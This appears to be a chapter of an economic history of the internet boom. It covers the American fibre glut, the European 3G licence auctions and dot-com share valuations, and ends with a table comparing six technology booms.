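In 2002 some people in the industry expected a shortage of capacity. The head of the TIA warned that some callers would pick up the phone and get no dial tone. OFS Fitel, which made fibre, used Merrill Lynch's revised estimate that traffic averaged 10.7% of capacity. OFS Fitel assumed that data traffic at its busiest was ten times the average, so carriers would need 107% of their capacity at peak times. Merrill Lynch thought the peak was only five or six times the average, so carriers would need about 59%.

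No general shortage developed. In 2005, according to *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005), about 85% of American fibre was still dark and traffic used less than 5% of total potential capacity, about the same as in 2001. Odlyzko's estimates suggest that traffic had grown more than tenfold since 2000. But better equipment had raised the capacity of each strand nearly as fast, so the percentage in use hardly changed.

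International demand for capacity grew 22-fold in the seven years to about 2009, or 56% a year, according to Cablefax's *TeleGeography Long Haul Bandwidth Demand Grows*. Carriers met it largely by sending more wavelengths of light through cables they already had. In 2011 companies installed 19 million miles of fibre in the United States, the most since 2000, even though much of the old fibre was still unused.

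They did so partly because newer fibre was better. Odlyzko wrote in 2023 that, as far as he could tell from people in the industry, much of the fibre from around 2000 was never lit. Carriers did use the empty conduits, though, by pulling new fibre through them. If he is right, traffic never filled the fibre laid during the boom, even though demand arrived, because newer fibre in the old conduits carried some of it.

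The price of internet transit, which is what a network pays to send traffic to the rest of the internet, kept falling. William Norton, an industry analyst who collected carriers' quotes, recorded monthly prices for each megabit per second of $675 in 2000, $75 in 2005 and about $5 in 2010. A builder who survived until 2005, when traffic was 15 times higher, would have sold transit at a ninth of the 2000 price.

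### Who bought the networks, and for how much

Bankruptcy removed a carrier's debt but usually left its network in operation. In 2002 Dreazen warned that carriers leaving bankruptcy without debt could undercut the others and cause more failures. In 2005 Young reported that the glut continued partly because companies such as Global Crossing had not shut down.

Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned investor, bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250m in 2003. At that price, all the new shares were worth about $407m, or 3% of the debts the company had listed. The old creditors received the other 38.5%, along with some cash and new notes.

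Networks also sold cheaply outside bankruptcy. Cincinnati Bell had paid about $3.2bn, including debt, for a national fibre network in 1999. It renamed the network Broadwing, expanded it, and in 2003 agreed to sell it for $129m, or 4% of what it had paid. Individual strands kept more of their value. The average resale price in 2005 was $350 to $400 a mile, although some sold for $35. If 40 million miles had cost $90bn, or about $2,250 a mile, the average resale price was about a sixth of the original cost.

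Buying at a low price did not guarantee a profit. Lighting a single connection between New York and Los Angeles cost millions of dollars, and running it cost another $45,000 to $50,000 a month. Prices were also still falling, so these buyers could not rely on steady earnings as the buyer in the invented example at the start could. Global Crossing kept losing money, and its new owner, Singapore Technologies Telemedia, had to put in more. It waited eight years for its return, until Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3bn, including debt.

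Some of the buyers who benefited most used the fibre themselves. Universities and banks bought dark fibre to run their own networks, and the cable company Comcast leased fibre from Level 3 for a national network. They saved money as long as the fibre cost them less than renting capacity, even if nobody could make a profit selling it.

WorldCom's creditors did better than Global Crossing's. Most of its bondholders received about 36 cents for each dollar they were owed, in new bonds and shares, when the company left bankruptcy as MCI in 2004. WorldCom still had millions of telephone customers, while Global Crossing depended much more on selling capacity to other carriers. The old shareholders of both companies received nothing. Verizon, an established local telephone company, bought MCI for about $8.5bn in 2006.

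### Which carriers survived

The safest companies had customers who already paid a monthly telephone bill. Verizon and the other established local companies could wait for fibre prices to recover, and they later bought some of the long-distance carriers. Qwest avoided bankruptcy despite heavy debts and accounting errors, largely because in 2000 it had bought US West, the local telephone company for fourteen western states.

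Level 3 had no such business. It survived because it could still raise money when others could not, including $500m in 2002 from a group led by Warren Buffett. This let it buy weaker rivals, and it shut down the network of at least one of them, Genuity, which reduced the glut slightly. In 2005 it was still spending more cash than it took in, but its chief executive, James Crowe, predicted that conditions would improve within "quarters, not years". It later bought Broadwing and Global Crossing.

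Level 3 remained independent until 2017, when CenturyLink, a telephone company that already owned Qwest, bought it for about $34bn including debt. By then Level 3 ran one of the largest internet networks in the world. Its shares had peaked above $130 in March 2000. CenturyLink's offer was worth about $4.43 a share when announced, adjusted for a consolidation of every 15 shares into one since the peak, so an investor who bought at the peak and held for sixteen years lost about 97%.

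## Europe's third-generation mobile licences

In 2000 and 2001, while American carriers were running out of money for their fibre networks, European phone companies paid governments more than $100bn for the right to offer the internet on mobile phones. They bid for licences to use radio frequencies set aside for third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry data much faster than existing ones. Mobile internet did become nearly universal, but it took more than a decade, and by then some of the companies had given up licences that had cost them billions.

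### How the bidding worked

Britain held the first auction, from 6 March to 27 April 2000. It offered five national licences that ran until the end of 2021. Thirteen companies entered, including the four that already ran British mobile networks. The government wanted a fifth competitor, so it reserved the largest licence for a newcomer.

Binmore and Klemperer (2001) helped to design the rules, which they describe in *The Biggest Auction Ever*. In an ascending auction, prices start low and rise until there are only as many bidders as licences. In each round, a company that is not the top bidder on any licence must, with a few exceptions, outbid another company or leave. A company that loses its lead on one licence can switch to another that now looks like better value, which keeps the prices of similar licences close together. The winners pay their own final bids but rarely need to bid much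 more than the strongest loser.

The government's advisers had expected the five licences to raise £1bn to £3bn together. Five newcomers dropped out when the price of the cheapest licence reached about £2bn, but the cable company NTL stayed in until it reached about £4bn. After 150 rounds, Vodafone paid £5.96bn for a large licence, the three other established companies paid about £4bn each, and the newcomer TIW paid £4.39bn. The total was £22.5bn, or about 2.5% of annual national income.

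Germany sold twelve blocks of frequencies that August. A company needed two blocks for a licence and could buy three. When one of the seven bidders quit, the other six could have taken two blocks each at about €5bn a licence. But the two largest companies kept bidding for a third block, because winning one would have forced out a competitor. Nobody else left, and the two gave up at €8.4bn a licence. Ewerhart and Moldovanu (2002), in *The German UMTS Design*, calculate that the six companies together paid almost €20bn extra for the same licences. According to *A stylized model of the German UMTS auction*, Deutsche Telekom officials later said, "The levels reached were insane."

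The table's revenue figures come from Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001) and Klemperer (2002). Most of the bidder numbers come from the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001).

| Country | Auction ended | Bidders | Licences offered | Revenue per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 2000 | 13 | 5 | €650 |
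| Netherlands | July 2000 | 6 | 5 | €170 |
| Germany | August 2000 | 7 | 4 to 6 | about €610 |
| Italy | October 2000 | 6 | 5 | €240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | 6 | 4 to 6 | €100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | 4 | 4 | €20 |
| Belgium | March 2001 | 3 | 4 | about €45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | 3 | 4 | about €45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | 5 | 4 | €95 |

Investors were losing confidence in 3G during these months, but that explains only part of the variation in prices. In the week before the Swiss auction was due to start, analysts still expected the licences to sell for €400 to €600 per person. Then companies agreed to bid jointly, which left four bidders for four licences, and they paid little more than the minimum price. Britain's licences cost over thirty times as much per person as Switzerland's, though both allowed companies to sell much the same service. An accurate adoption forecast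 was therefore worth far more to a company bidding in Switzerland than to one bidding in Britain.

### Did the winners simply guess too high?

The winner's curse is the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Suppose nine companies bid for one licence that will turn out to be worth £4bn. Their estimates run from £2bn to £6bn in steps of £500m, so the average is exactly right. If each company bids up to its own estimate, the price rises until the second most optimistic company quits at £5.5bn. The winner has estimated £6bn and thinks it has made £500m, but it has lost £1.5bn. A careful bidder allows for this by stopping below its own estimate, especially if it has many rivals.

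The British result partly fits this pattern. The final price was about twice the level at which most of the newcomers had quit, largely because NTL kept bidding. But NTL may have had good reason to value a licence more than other newcomers did, since its cable networks covered a third of British households and it owned about 2,000 base stations. The established companies risked losing existing customers if they had no 3G licence, so it could make sense for them to pay more than the new services alone would earn.

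At the time, many people other than the winners thought the licence prices were reasonable. About two months after the British auction, two foreign phone companies bought into the newcomer's licence at a valuation of around £6bn, over a third more than it had cost. Ewerhart and Moldovanu cite a major investment bank that valued each German licence at €14.75bn if there were six competitors, far more than the winners paid. A study of share prices, cited by Binmore and Klemperer, found no sign that investors thought the British winners had overpaid.

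The winner's curse probably added to the price, but most of the overpayment seems to have come from optimism that much of the market shared. An ascending auction can reduce the curse because bidders learn from when their rivals quit, but it offers little protection when the rivals are making the same mistake. The National Audit Office found that seeing competitors bid high gave companies more confidence to do the same.

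### Waiting for mobile data

The UMTS Forum, an industry group named after Europe's 3G standard, forecast that 3G services would bring operators $322bn a year by 2010 (UMTS Forum slides, 2001). It also expected non-voice revenue to overtake voice revenue by 2004, according to RCR Wireless' *UMTS Forum makes 3G predictions*.

Vodafone, the world's largest mobile company, was more cautious but still too optimistic. *Analysts doubt Vodafone's data ambitions* (Gregson, 2002) reports that the company had hoped to earn up to 25% of its revenue from data by 2004, then lowered the target to 20%. Data supplied 7.1% of the group's service revenue in the year to September 2001, according to Tech Monitor, and only 16.5% in the half-year to September 2004, according to Vodafone's results call (2004).

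Even these figures overstate what the licences earned, because "data" included text messages, which already worked on the old networks. Vodafone's *Key Performance Indicators* show that, outside Japan, data other than messages made up only 1.6% of service revenue in December 2003. Vodafone did not launch commercial 3G service in Europe until February 2004, starting with a card for laptops, according to DW's *Vodafone Launches UMTS Service in Europe* (2004). At a 10% cost of capital, a £5.96bn licence that earned nothing for four years would have to be worth £8.7bn by then to break even.

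The British newcomer, by then called 3, started earlier. It had just over 210,000 customers by December 2003, according to reports collected by UMTS World, and 14% of its revenue came from data. It had therefore paid about £21,000 in licence fees per customer.

The main technical obstacle in the early years was a lack of suitable phones and network equipment. In May 2002 Vodafone did not expect 3G phones to be widely available until 2004, according to The Register (2002). Operators could sell 3G phones by 2004, but data revenue still fell well short of the forecasts. The UMTS Forum had expected revenue from services other than voice to overtake voice revenue by that year. In early 2008 these services supplied only 10–15% of mobile revenue in developed markets, according to a study commissioned by the Forum and described in *Making the Case for 3G LTE* (2008). The new forecast was 36% by 2015.

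Smartphones made the forecasts of mobile internet use come true. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and a 3G version in 2008, and phones running Google's Android soon followed. About half of British adults had a smartphone by 2013, thirteen years after the auction.

The delay was especially expensive because the licences were due to expire. The National Audit Office calculated that the British licences had cost about £560 for each mobile phone in use. To earn 10% a year over a 20-year licence, companies needed about £5.50 of extra profit a month from each phone, after paying to build and run the networks. If the profit did not begin for eight years, they would need almost £15 a month for the remaining twelve.

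### Write-downs and returned licences

A licence was worth the revenue a company expected to earn minus the cost of building and running its network. If a company expected revenue worth £20bn today and costs of £16bn, it could pay up to £4bn for the licence. A 10% fall in expected revenue would cut the licence's value to £2bn, and a 20% fall would cut it to zero. Klemperer reports that before the 2001 auctions, analysts typically expected them to raise about €50 a head, a tenth of what they had predicted a year earlier.

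By September 2001, an index of European telecom shares had fallen to less than a third of its level during the British auction. The licences were only one cause, since the fibre crash and heavy takeover spending hurt the same companies. The debts of the main European mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled during 2000, and credit-rating agencies downgraded nearly the whole industry, including companies that had not won licences.

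British Telecom (BT) had £27.9bn of debt by March 2001, including £9.4bn from buying licences in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. In May 2001 it announced its first annual loss, of £1bn, which was mainly due to a £3bn writedown of its German mobile subsidiary. Standard & Poor's cut BT's credit rating to A- and Moody's cut it to Baa1. Analysts expected the downgrades to add £30m a year to its interest bill. mmO2, the mobile business that BT had since spun off, lost about £10bn in the year to March 2003, mostly from writing down licences and past acquisitions. Vodafone lost even more, £16.2bn in the year to March 2002, but mostly from the falling book value of companies it had bought.

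Some companies gave up or lost their licences. In August 2001 the Finnish company Sonera returned its Norwegian licence for nothing. It had spent €4bn on licences across Europe, and the Financial Times reported that most analysts now valued them at zero. In Germany, MobilCom handed back its licence in 2003. The regulator later revoked the licence of another newcomer, owned by Sonera and Spain's Telefónica, after it had stopped trying to build a network.

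Those two newcomers had paid €16.8bn for four blocks of frequencies. Germany auctioned the blocks again in 2010 and raised less than €360m, about 2% of the original price. People were buying smartphones by then, and demand for mobile data was growing as companies had hoped in 2000. But Germany was selling many other frequencies at the same time, and companies no longer needed those blocks to offer mobile internet. Britain's 2013 auction for fourth-generation services raised £2.4bn, according to the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction*, about a tenth of the total in 2000.

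### Where the licence money went

Odlyzko ranks the 3G auctions and American long-distance fibre as the two biggest investment disasters of the internet bubble, counting only money that companies actually spent. Many economists would object to treating them alike, because even an excessive licence fee only transfers money from a phone company to the government, whereas laying fibre that nobody uses consumes labour and materials that could have produced something else. Britain used the £22.5bn it raised to pay down the national debt.

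Licence fees can benefit the economy if they replace taxes, which discourage some useful work and investment. A common estimate of this damage is about 33 cents for every dollar raised. By that estimate, raising £22.5bn through taxes would have cost Britain another £7.4bn.

Phone companies warned that they would have to pass the licence fees on to customers. Binmore and Klemperer reply that if the government suddenly refunded the fees with interest in 2010, the companies would have no reason to cut their prices, because they would already be charging whatever earned them the most profit. The refund would go to shareholders. This argument seems right as long as companies compete and regulators do not let them raise charges to recover the fees.

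It is harder to know whether the fees delayed the networks. Bidders told the National Audit Office that the auction had made it much more difficult to raise money. In heise online's *The billion-dollar game* (2025), an executive at Telefónica's German subsidiary still complains that auction costs "tie up investment funds for years". But Vodafone and Hutchison, the Hong Kong group behind 3, said the high price gave them a reason to build faster. At least four of the five British winners had arranged funding for their networks by the summer of 2001. The fees probably hurt newcomers such as MobilCom more, since they had no large mobile network of their own to help pay for 3G.

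The transfer argument also applies only to the licence fees. Klemperer notes that companies expected to spend far more on building the networks than on the licences. That spending used labour and equipment, and if the companies built too early, they wasted some of both, as the builders of unused fibre did.

If a company pays £4bn for an asset that turns out to be worth £1bn, its shareholders lose £3bn, whether the asset is a licence or a cable. Taxpayers gain only if it is a licence, because the government receives the extra £3bn. A shareholder who also paid taxes in the country that sold the licence might recover a little of the money. The German government, Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder, recovered much more because it also collected the payments for German licences.

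### Who made money from the mobile internet

Operators earned a great deal of revenue from smartphone users, but they had to carry much more traffic for it while their older business became less profitable. Worldwide mobile service revenue grew by 6% in 2010 even though the average price per minute of a call fell by 10%, according to Vodafone (2011). European operators' mobile revenue, however, fell for several years after 2010, partly because of competition and regulators' limits on some charges, even as their data traffic multiplied.

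Much of the new profit went to companies that had not bought licences. Apple became the most profitable phone maker, and operators often subsidised its phones to attract customers. Google and Facebook sold advertising to people who reached them over the operators' networks. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp replaced many of the text messages that had supplied most of the operators' early data revenue.

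An investor who foresaw in 2000 that the profits would go to phone makers could still have lost heavily. Apple did not yet make a phone, and Facebook did not exist. The obvious choice was Nokia, then the world's largest mobile phone maker and one of Europe's most valuable companies. Nokia failed to keep up with the iPhone and Android, and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

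## The dot-com companies and their shares

Amazon was a dot-com, a company that did business mainly over the internet, and Cisco made the equipment that directs internet traffic. Both companies later prospered, but investors who bought their shares at the height of the internet boom saw them fall by about 90% within three years. Nokia's shareholders, by contrast, lost money because they had picked a phone maker that fell behind. Forecasts of how many people would go online were right or too low. Economists still disagree about whether share prices at the peak were reasonable.

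### What forecasters expected

The table compares three well-known forecasts with estimates of what happened. The user numbers come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the sales figure from the research firm comScore.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, 1996: internet users worldwide in 2000 | 152 million | about 400 million |
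| Experts cited by the US Commerce Department, 1998: people online in 2005 | 1 billion | about 1 billion |
| Forrester Research, 1999: American online retail sales in 2004, including travel | $184bn | about $117bn |

The Commerce Department's adoption forecast was very good, but it appeared in the same publication as the false claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Forrester's sales forecast was more than 50% too high. The error looks even larger beside the Census Bureau's official figure of about $70bn, but that figure excludes most travel bookings, which Forrester had counted.

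Online sales as measured by comScore reached Forrester's forecast level in about 2007, three years late. At a 12% discount rate, a three-year delay removes 29% of an investment's value, far less than internet shares lost. Three forecasts are too few to judge the forecasting industry, but they suggest that a shortage of internet users was not shareholders' main problem.

### The Nasdaq's fifteen years

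Most of the new technology companies listed their shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of the shares traded there, closed at a record 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78% to 1,114, its level in August 1996. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, put the loss of market value at $4.4tn.

The index did not close above its old peak until 23 April 2015. Adjusted for inflation, it did not recover until January 2018, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

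Even that date makes the returns of investors in 2000 look better than they were, because failed companies drop out of the index and new ones join. Google and Facebook, which listed in 2004 and 2012, helped to lift the index, but investors could not have bought their shares on the exchange in 2000. Specialist internet shares also fell faster than the Nasdaq as a whole. An index of 400 of them rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months.

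### Amazon, Cisco and Webvan

Amazon, Cisco and the online grocer Webvan all depended on the growth of the internet, but their businesses and finances were very different. The share prices below are closing prices at the time, except for Webvan's low, which is its last price before it shut.

| | Amazon | Cisco | Webvan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Online shop | Network equipment | Online groceries |
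| Main financing | Share sale, then about $2bn of convertible bonds | Its own profits and shares | Venture capital and share sales |
| High price | $106.69 (December 1999) | $80.06 (March 2000) | $24.88 (first day of trading, November 1999) |
| Low price | $5.97 (2001) | $8.60 (October 2002) | $0.06 (July 2001) |
| Fall | 94% | 89% | more than 99% |
| Return to the high price | October 2009 | December 2025 | Never; closed July 2001 |

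Cisco was the safest of the three. It was very profitable, led its industry and had no long-term debt. Many of its customers were telecom carriers that later went bankrupt, and its revenue fell by 15% between its 2001 and 2002 financial years. That decline cannot by itself explain the 89% fall in its share price.

The price investors had paid explains much more. Cisco earned 36 cents a share in its 2000 financial year, so a buyer at $80 paid about 220 times annual earnings. By the 2025 financial year, earnings had risen sevenfold to $2.55 a share, but investors were paying only about 31 times earnings, a seventh of the old multiple. These changes offset each other, and Cisco did not close above its March 2000 record until 10 December 2025, when it reached $80.25.

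Dividends improve the result slightly. Cisco began paying them in 2011 and had paid roughly $16 a share by the end of 2025. By a rough calculation, an investor who bought at the peak and reinvested every dividend would have made about 50% in total, or 1.6% a year. American consumer prices rose by about 90% over those nearly 26 years, so the investor still lost purchasing power.

Amazon's sales rose from $1.6bn in 1999 to $3.9bn in 2002, but it lost $1.4bn in 2000 alone. In February 2000, a month before the Nasdaq's peak, it sold €690m of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares if the price rises high enough. A few months later, it would have found that money much harder to raise. Amazon made its first annual profit in 2003.

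An investor who bought Amazon shares at their 1999 peak waited almost ten years to break even, but by the end of 2025 the shares were worth about 40 times the purchase price. To earn that return, the investor had to forecast correctly, choose Amazon over its rivals, and keep the shares after they had lost 94% of their value.

Webvan came closest to an infrastructure overbuild. In 1999 it ordered about $1bn of automated warehouses, before it knew how many people would buy groceries online. In 2000 it took in $178m and lost $453m. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts Webvan with FreshDirect, which developed its delivery system slowly from one site in Queens, New York, and put off expanding to other cities. Online grocery shopping did become common, but about two decades after Webvan ordered its warehouses.

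The toy shop eToys shows how little revenue could support a high share price. At $86 a share it was worth $7.7bn, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading toy chain. Yet eToys took in $30m in 1999, as much as Toys "R" Us took in a single day, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Its chief executive said the company was losing money on purpose to build its brand. The shares fell to 9 cents, and eToys shut in March 2001.

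### How many dot-coms survived

Goldfarb and colleagues studied 788 internet companies that had asked one venture capital fund for money between 1998 and 2002, and found that 48% of the businesses were still operating in 2004. When they adjusted for companies they could not follow for the full period, 53% survived at least five years. This failure rate is much lower than the roughly 90% that people often guess for dot-coms.

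The 48% survival rate is for all 788 companies in the sample, most of which never received venture capital. Among the 113 that did, 59 survived, or 52%. Press reports sometimes confuse the two groups. VentureBeat's *only half of bubble era companies out of business*, for example, describes the 48% as the survival rate of venture-backed companies.

These figures depend on what counts as a company and as survival. Goldfarb and colleagues left out ventures that never launched a website with something to sell, which is reasonable but raises the survival rate. They also counted acquired companies as survivors, since the service continued. Without those 57 companies, the rate falls to about 40%.

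The dot-coms did not close at an unusually high rate. On average, 14% of them closed each year from 2000 to 2004, compared with 15% a year among American car makers between 1900 and 1909. In 1921 alone, 30% of tyre makers left the industry. A separate study of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, summarised by CIO Index, found that 55% were still active at least two years after the Nasdaq's low.

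Investors can lose money on a company that survives. In Goldfarb and colleagues' sample, 138 companies had each raised at least $3m, for a total of $2.92bn. Half had closed. Another 17, worth an average of $72.6m each, had been able to pay their investors, usually because they were acquired. Even if the investors had owned every share of those 17, they would have received only about $1.2bn. The other 52 were still private companies of unknown value.

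Investors lost 44.5% a year on the companies that had closed or paid out. If each of the remaining 52 had later sold for the same average price as the 17, investors would have earned 11.1% a year on the whole group. The researchers considered that optimistic.

The timing of a dot-com investment mattered as much as the choice of company. Goldfarb and his colleagues cite Hendershott's study of more than 435 venture-backed dot-coms, in which each dollar invested between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all the gain came from a handful of investments made between 1995 and 1997. Investors who first bought in 1999 had much better evidence that people would use the internet, but they had missed most of the companies that made money.

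### Why there may have been too few dot-coms

Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that entrepreneurs founded about 50,000 dot-coms between 1998 and 2002. Goldfarb and colleagues nevertheless argue that there were too few. They think investors put too much money into too few companies because those investors believed in a strategy called "get big fast". A company following it would spend heavily on growth and worry about profit later, on the theory that the first to become large in each market would keep out later rivals.

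Almost nobody had evidence that backing large, expensive companies worked, because the industry was too young. The researchers attribute the spread of this strategy to a belief cascade, in which people copy each other's decisions and ignore their own information. Suppose five venture capitalists in a row back large companies. The sixth has some evidence that a small company would do better, but assumes that the other five had good reasons and backs a large one too. Later investors do the same. The apparent agreement among many investors then rests on the evidence of the first five, which may have been misleading by chance.

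The belief could keep smaller companies out in several ways. An entrepreneur who wanted to sell groceries online in one city might give up after seeing Webvan's budget. Large companies also bid up programmers' wages. When the strategy failed, investors cut funding for internet companies of all sizes. New commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1bn in the last quarter of 1999 to $283m in the third quarter of 2001.

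After allowing for when each company started and how it planned to earn revenue, the researchers found no reliable link between funding and survival. If "get big fast" had been a good strategy, companies with more money should have survived more often. The result is decent evidence against the strategy, because venture capitalists try to choose the best companies, which should have given the companies they funded an advantage. But venture capitalists may also close a mediocre company sooner than a founder would, which would hide some of the benefit of funding.

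The evidence that too few companies started is weaker, because it rests on the survival rate, which the researchers read as a sign that the dot-coms faced little competition. But a website is also cheap to keep open, so a small dot-com could survive where a struggling car maker could not. The researchers acknowledge that they did not observe people deciding against starting a company. They claim that investors should have spread their money among more companies in smaller amounts, not that the industry needed more money in total.

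### The case that prices were reasonable

Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, answer the question in their title with "Not necessarily." Their argument begins with a standard formula for a company whose dividend grows at a constant rate forever:

P/D = 1/(r − g)

If a company's dividend grows at a constant rate, its share price should equal next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and that growth rate. Suppose investors require 20%. If they are sure the dividend will grow at 14%, the share is worth 1/0.06, or about 17 times next year's dividend. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 10% or 18%, which still averages 14%. The share is worth 10 times the dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, so its value today is the average, 30 times the dividend. Uncertainty about growth nearly doubles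 the price because faster growth adds much more value than slower growth removes.

Pastor and Veronesi give a more dramatic example. At a required return of 20%, a price of 50 times the dividend requires growth of 18% if growth is certain. If growth could be anywhere within a range, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 percentage points, the average needs to be only 13.06%. But the top of that range is 19.99%, almost equal to the required return, and at that rate the formula values the share at more than 7,000 times its dividend. Much of the price therefore comes from a small chance that extraordinary growth continues forever.

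In their full model, they avoid this problem by assuming that competition eventually removes a company's exceptional profits. For the Nasdaq as a whole, they expect this to take 20 years on average. They also compare share prices with book value (the shareholders' stake as recorded in a company's accounts) because many technology companies paid no dividends. On 10 March 2000, Nasdaq shares traded at 8.55 times book value.

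In one version of their model, Pastor and Veronesi assume that Nasdaq companies would earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges. They also assume an equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares rather than safe bonds, of 3%. If investors had been certain about future profits, Nasdaq shares would have been worth 4.87 times book value. The actual ratio was 8.55, which the model matches only if investors' uncertainty about the average extra profit had a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points.

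Anyone can justify a price by choosing a convenient amount of uncertainty, so the researchers looked for an independent check. Greater uncertainty should make share prices more volatile, because each piece of news changes investors' expectations more. The model gives annual volatility of 47% with the uncertainty needed to justify the prices, and 25% without any uncertainty. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. Across 2,691 Nasdaq companies, those whose prices required more uncertainty also tended to have more volatile shares.

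The model can also explain much of the first year's fall. Nasdaq companies' return on book value dropped from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. If investors had learned from this as the model assumes, the value of Nasdaq shares would have fallen from 6.9 to 3.4 times book value over the year, and the actual ratio fell to 3.5.

These results show that a sensible investor could have paid the peak price, but not that investors reasoned this way. Volatility is an imperfect check, since prices would also be volatile if excited traders kept changing their minds. The results are also sensitive to the equity premium. If the premium is 5% instead of 3% and the other assumptions stay the same, the peak price requires enough uncertainty to produce volatility of 76%, well above the observed level.

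Some individual prices are harder to defend. Cisco's share price was justified only if investors expected its profit rate to exceed that of older companies by 4 percentage points for about 15 years, which is plausible for such a successful company. Amazon's price required a gap of about 10 points, at a time when its annual losses exceeded its book value. The researchers' assumptions nonetheless implied that Amazon would most likely become profitable in 2004, close to the actual date of 2003.

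If Pastor and Veronesi are right, investors' uncertainty about profits supported dot-com share prices. Knowing how many people would use the internet would have removed little of that uncertainty.

### Why sceptics did not bring prices down

Other economists think the prices were too high and ask why sceptical investors did not correct them. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If few people can do this, optimists set the price, because pessimists who own no shares have nothing to sell.

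In *DotCom Mania*, Ofek and Richardson found several signs that internet shares were hard to sell short. In February 2000, short sellers had borrowed an average of 2.8% of an internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% at other companies. Brokers also paid short sellers an average of 4.3% interest on the cash from selling internet shares, compared with 5.4% for other shares. A lower rate is usually a sign that shares are scarce.

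Options provided a further test, because a trader can combine them with a bond to get the same payoff as a share. If the share costs more than this combination, traders should sell the share short and buy the combination until the gap closes. A gap that remains after allowing for trading costs means something is stopping them. Ofek and Richardson found such gaps in 36% of the option pairs they checked for internet companies, compared with 24% for other companies.

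Their most direct evidence comes from lockups, agreements that stop founders and early investors from selling for a period after a company lists its shares, often six months. When a lockup ended, many people who knew the company well could sell for the first time. In the ten trading days before and after that date, the shares fell by about 8.6% compared with other internet shares. Everyone knew the date in advance, so the shares should not have fallen predictably if the market had priced them sensibly.

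Ofek and Richardson also report a longer-term effect of up to 35%, most of which is the loss of an earlier advantage rather than a fall. Before the crash, newly listed companies beat the internet index by 0.23% a day while their lockups lasted, then roughly kept pace with it in the months after the lockups ended. An unusually large number of lockups ended during 2000, and Ofek and Richardson argue that this helped to burst the bubble.

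Difficulty with short selling cannot be the whole explanation. An extra cost of about one percentage point a year would not deter anyone who knew that the shares were about to fall by 80%, but short sellers faced the risk that the shares might double first. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) calculates that the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales gained almost 100% between the end of September 1999 and February 2000. A fund that had sold $100m of them short in September would have been down nearly $100m five months later.

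Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions, were best placed to bet against the boom. Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the holdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the SEC. In March 2000 the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in expensive technology shares, which made up only 21% of the market. The reports left out short positions, so the researchers also checked how the funds' returns moved with technology shares. They found no sign that short sales offset the holdings.

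The fund managers tended to sell each technology share before its price collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5% a quarter, and the managers showed no such skill with other kinds of shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the funds knew prices were too high and expected to get out in time. That fits the evidence better than the funds not knowing this, although skilled stock-pickers who believed in the technology as much as anyone else might also have sold well.

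Betting against the boom too early was costly. Of the few largest hedge fund managers, Tiger Management had the least money in technology shares. It lost clients and closed before the crash that would have proved it right. The investment chief at Soros Fund Management, another large manager, said that in 1999 his firm had called the end of the internet bubble too early. The firm later bought technology shares. The managers in the sample owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so they could not have stopped the boom on their own, and each had reason to wait until others were ready to sell.

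Both institutions and amateur investors bought technology shares as prices rose. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) finds that institutions bought more of the newly available shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. When prices began to fall that month, institutions sold heavily and individuals bought faster than before, especially customers of discount brokers. Institutions held a smaller stake in internet companies specifically. They owned 26% of the shares at the typical internet company in March 2000, compared with 40% at other companies, according to Ofek and Richardson.

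## What the cases share and how often technology booms end in a crash

Forecasters in the 1990s underestimated how many people would use the internet, while the promoters of Britain's railways in the 1840s counted the same passengers several times. Share prices fell by more than 60% in both cases. The table compares these two episodes with the other four. It describes the typical builder, so it leaves out exceptions such as Global Crossing, whose demand forecast was about right.

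| | British railways, 1830s | British railways, 1840s | US electric holding companies, 1920s | US long-distance fibre, late 1990s | European 3G licences, 2000–01 | Dot-coms, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage forecast | Too low | Too high on most new lines | Right, but about 7 years late | Far too high | Right, but about 10 years late | Right or too low |
| Revenue or price forecast | Nearly met within a few years | Revenue a third or more below forecast | Expected growth; revenue fell 9% | Prices fell far faster than expected | Data revenue far below forecast | Online sales about 3 years late |
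| Cost forecast | Half the actual cost | About 75% over plan | Some paid too much for utilities | Capacity became much cheaper to add | Licences cost far more than expected | Often too low for delivering goods |
| Main source of money | Shares paid for in instalments | Shares paid for in instalments | Bonds and preferred shares | Bonds, bank loans, vendor financing | Phone companies' borrowing | Venture capital and share sales |
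| Life of the assets | Decades | Decades | Decades | Decades, but better fibre came within about 10 years | About 20 years | A few years, except warehouses |
| Size of the fall | Shares 17% below money paid in (1840) | 64% (share index) | 24% across Insull's group; nearly everything at the top | 95% or more at many new carriers | Over two thirds (telecom share index) | 78% (Nasdaq) |
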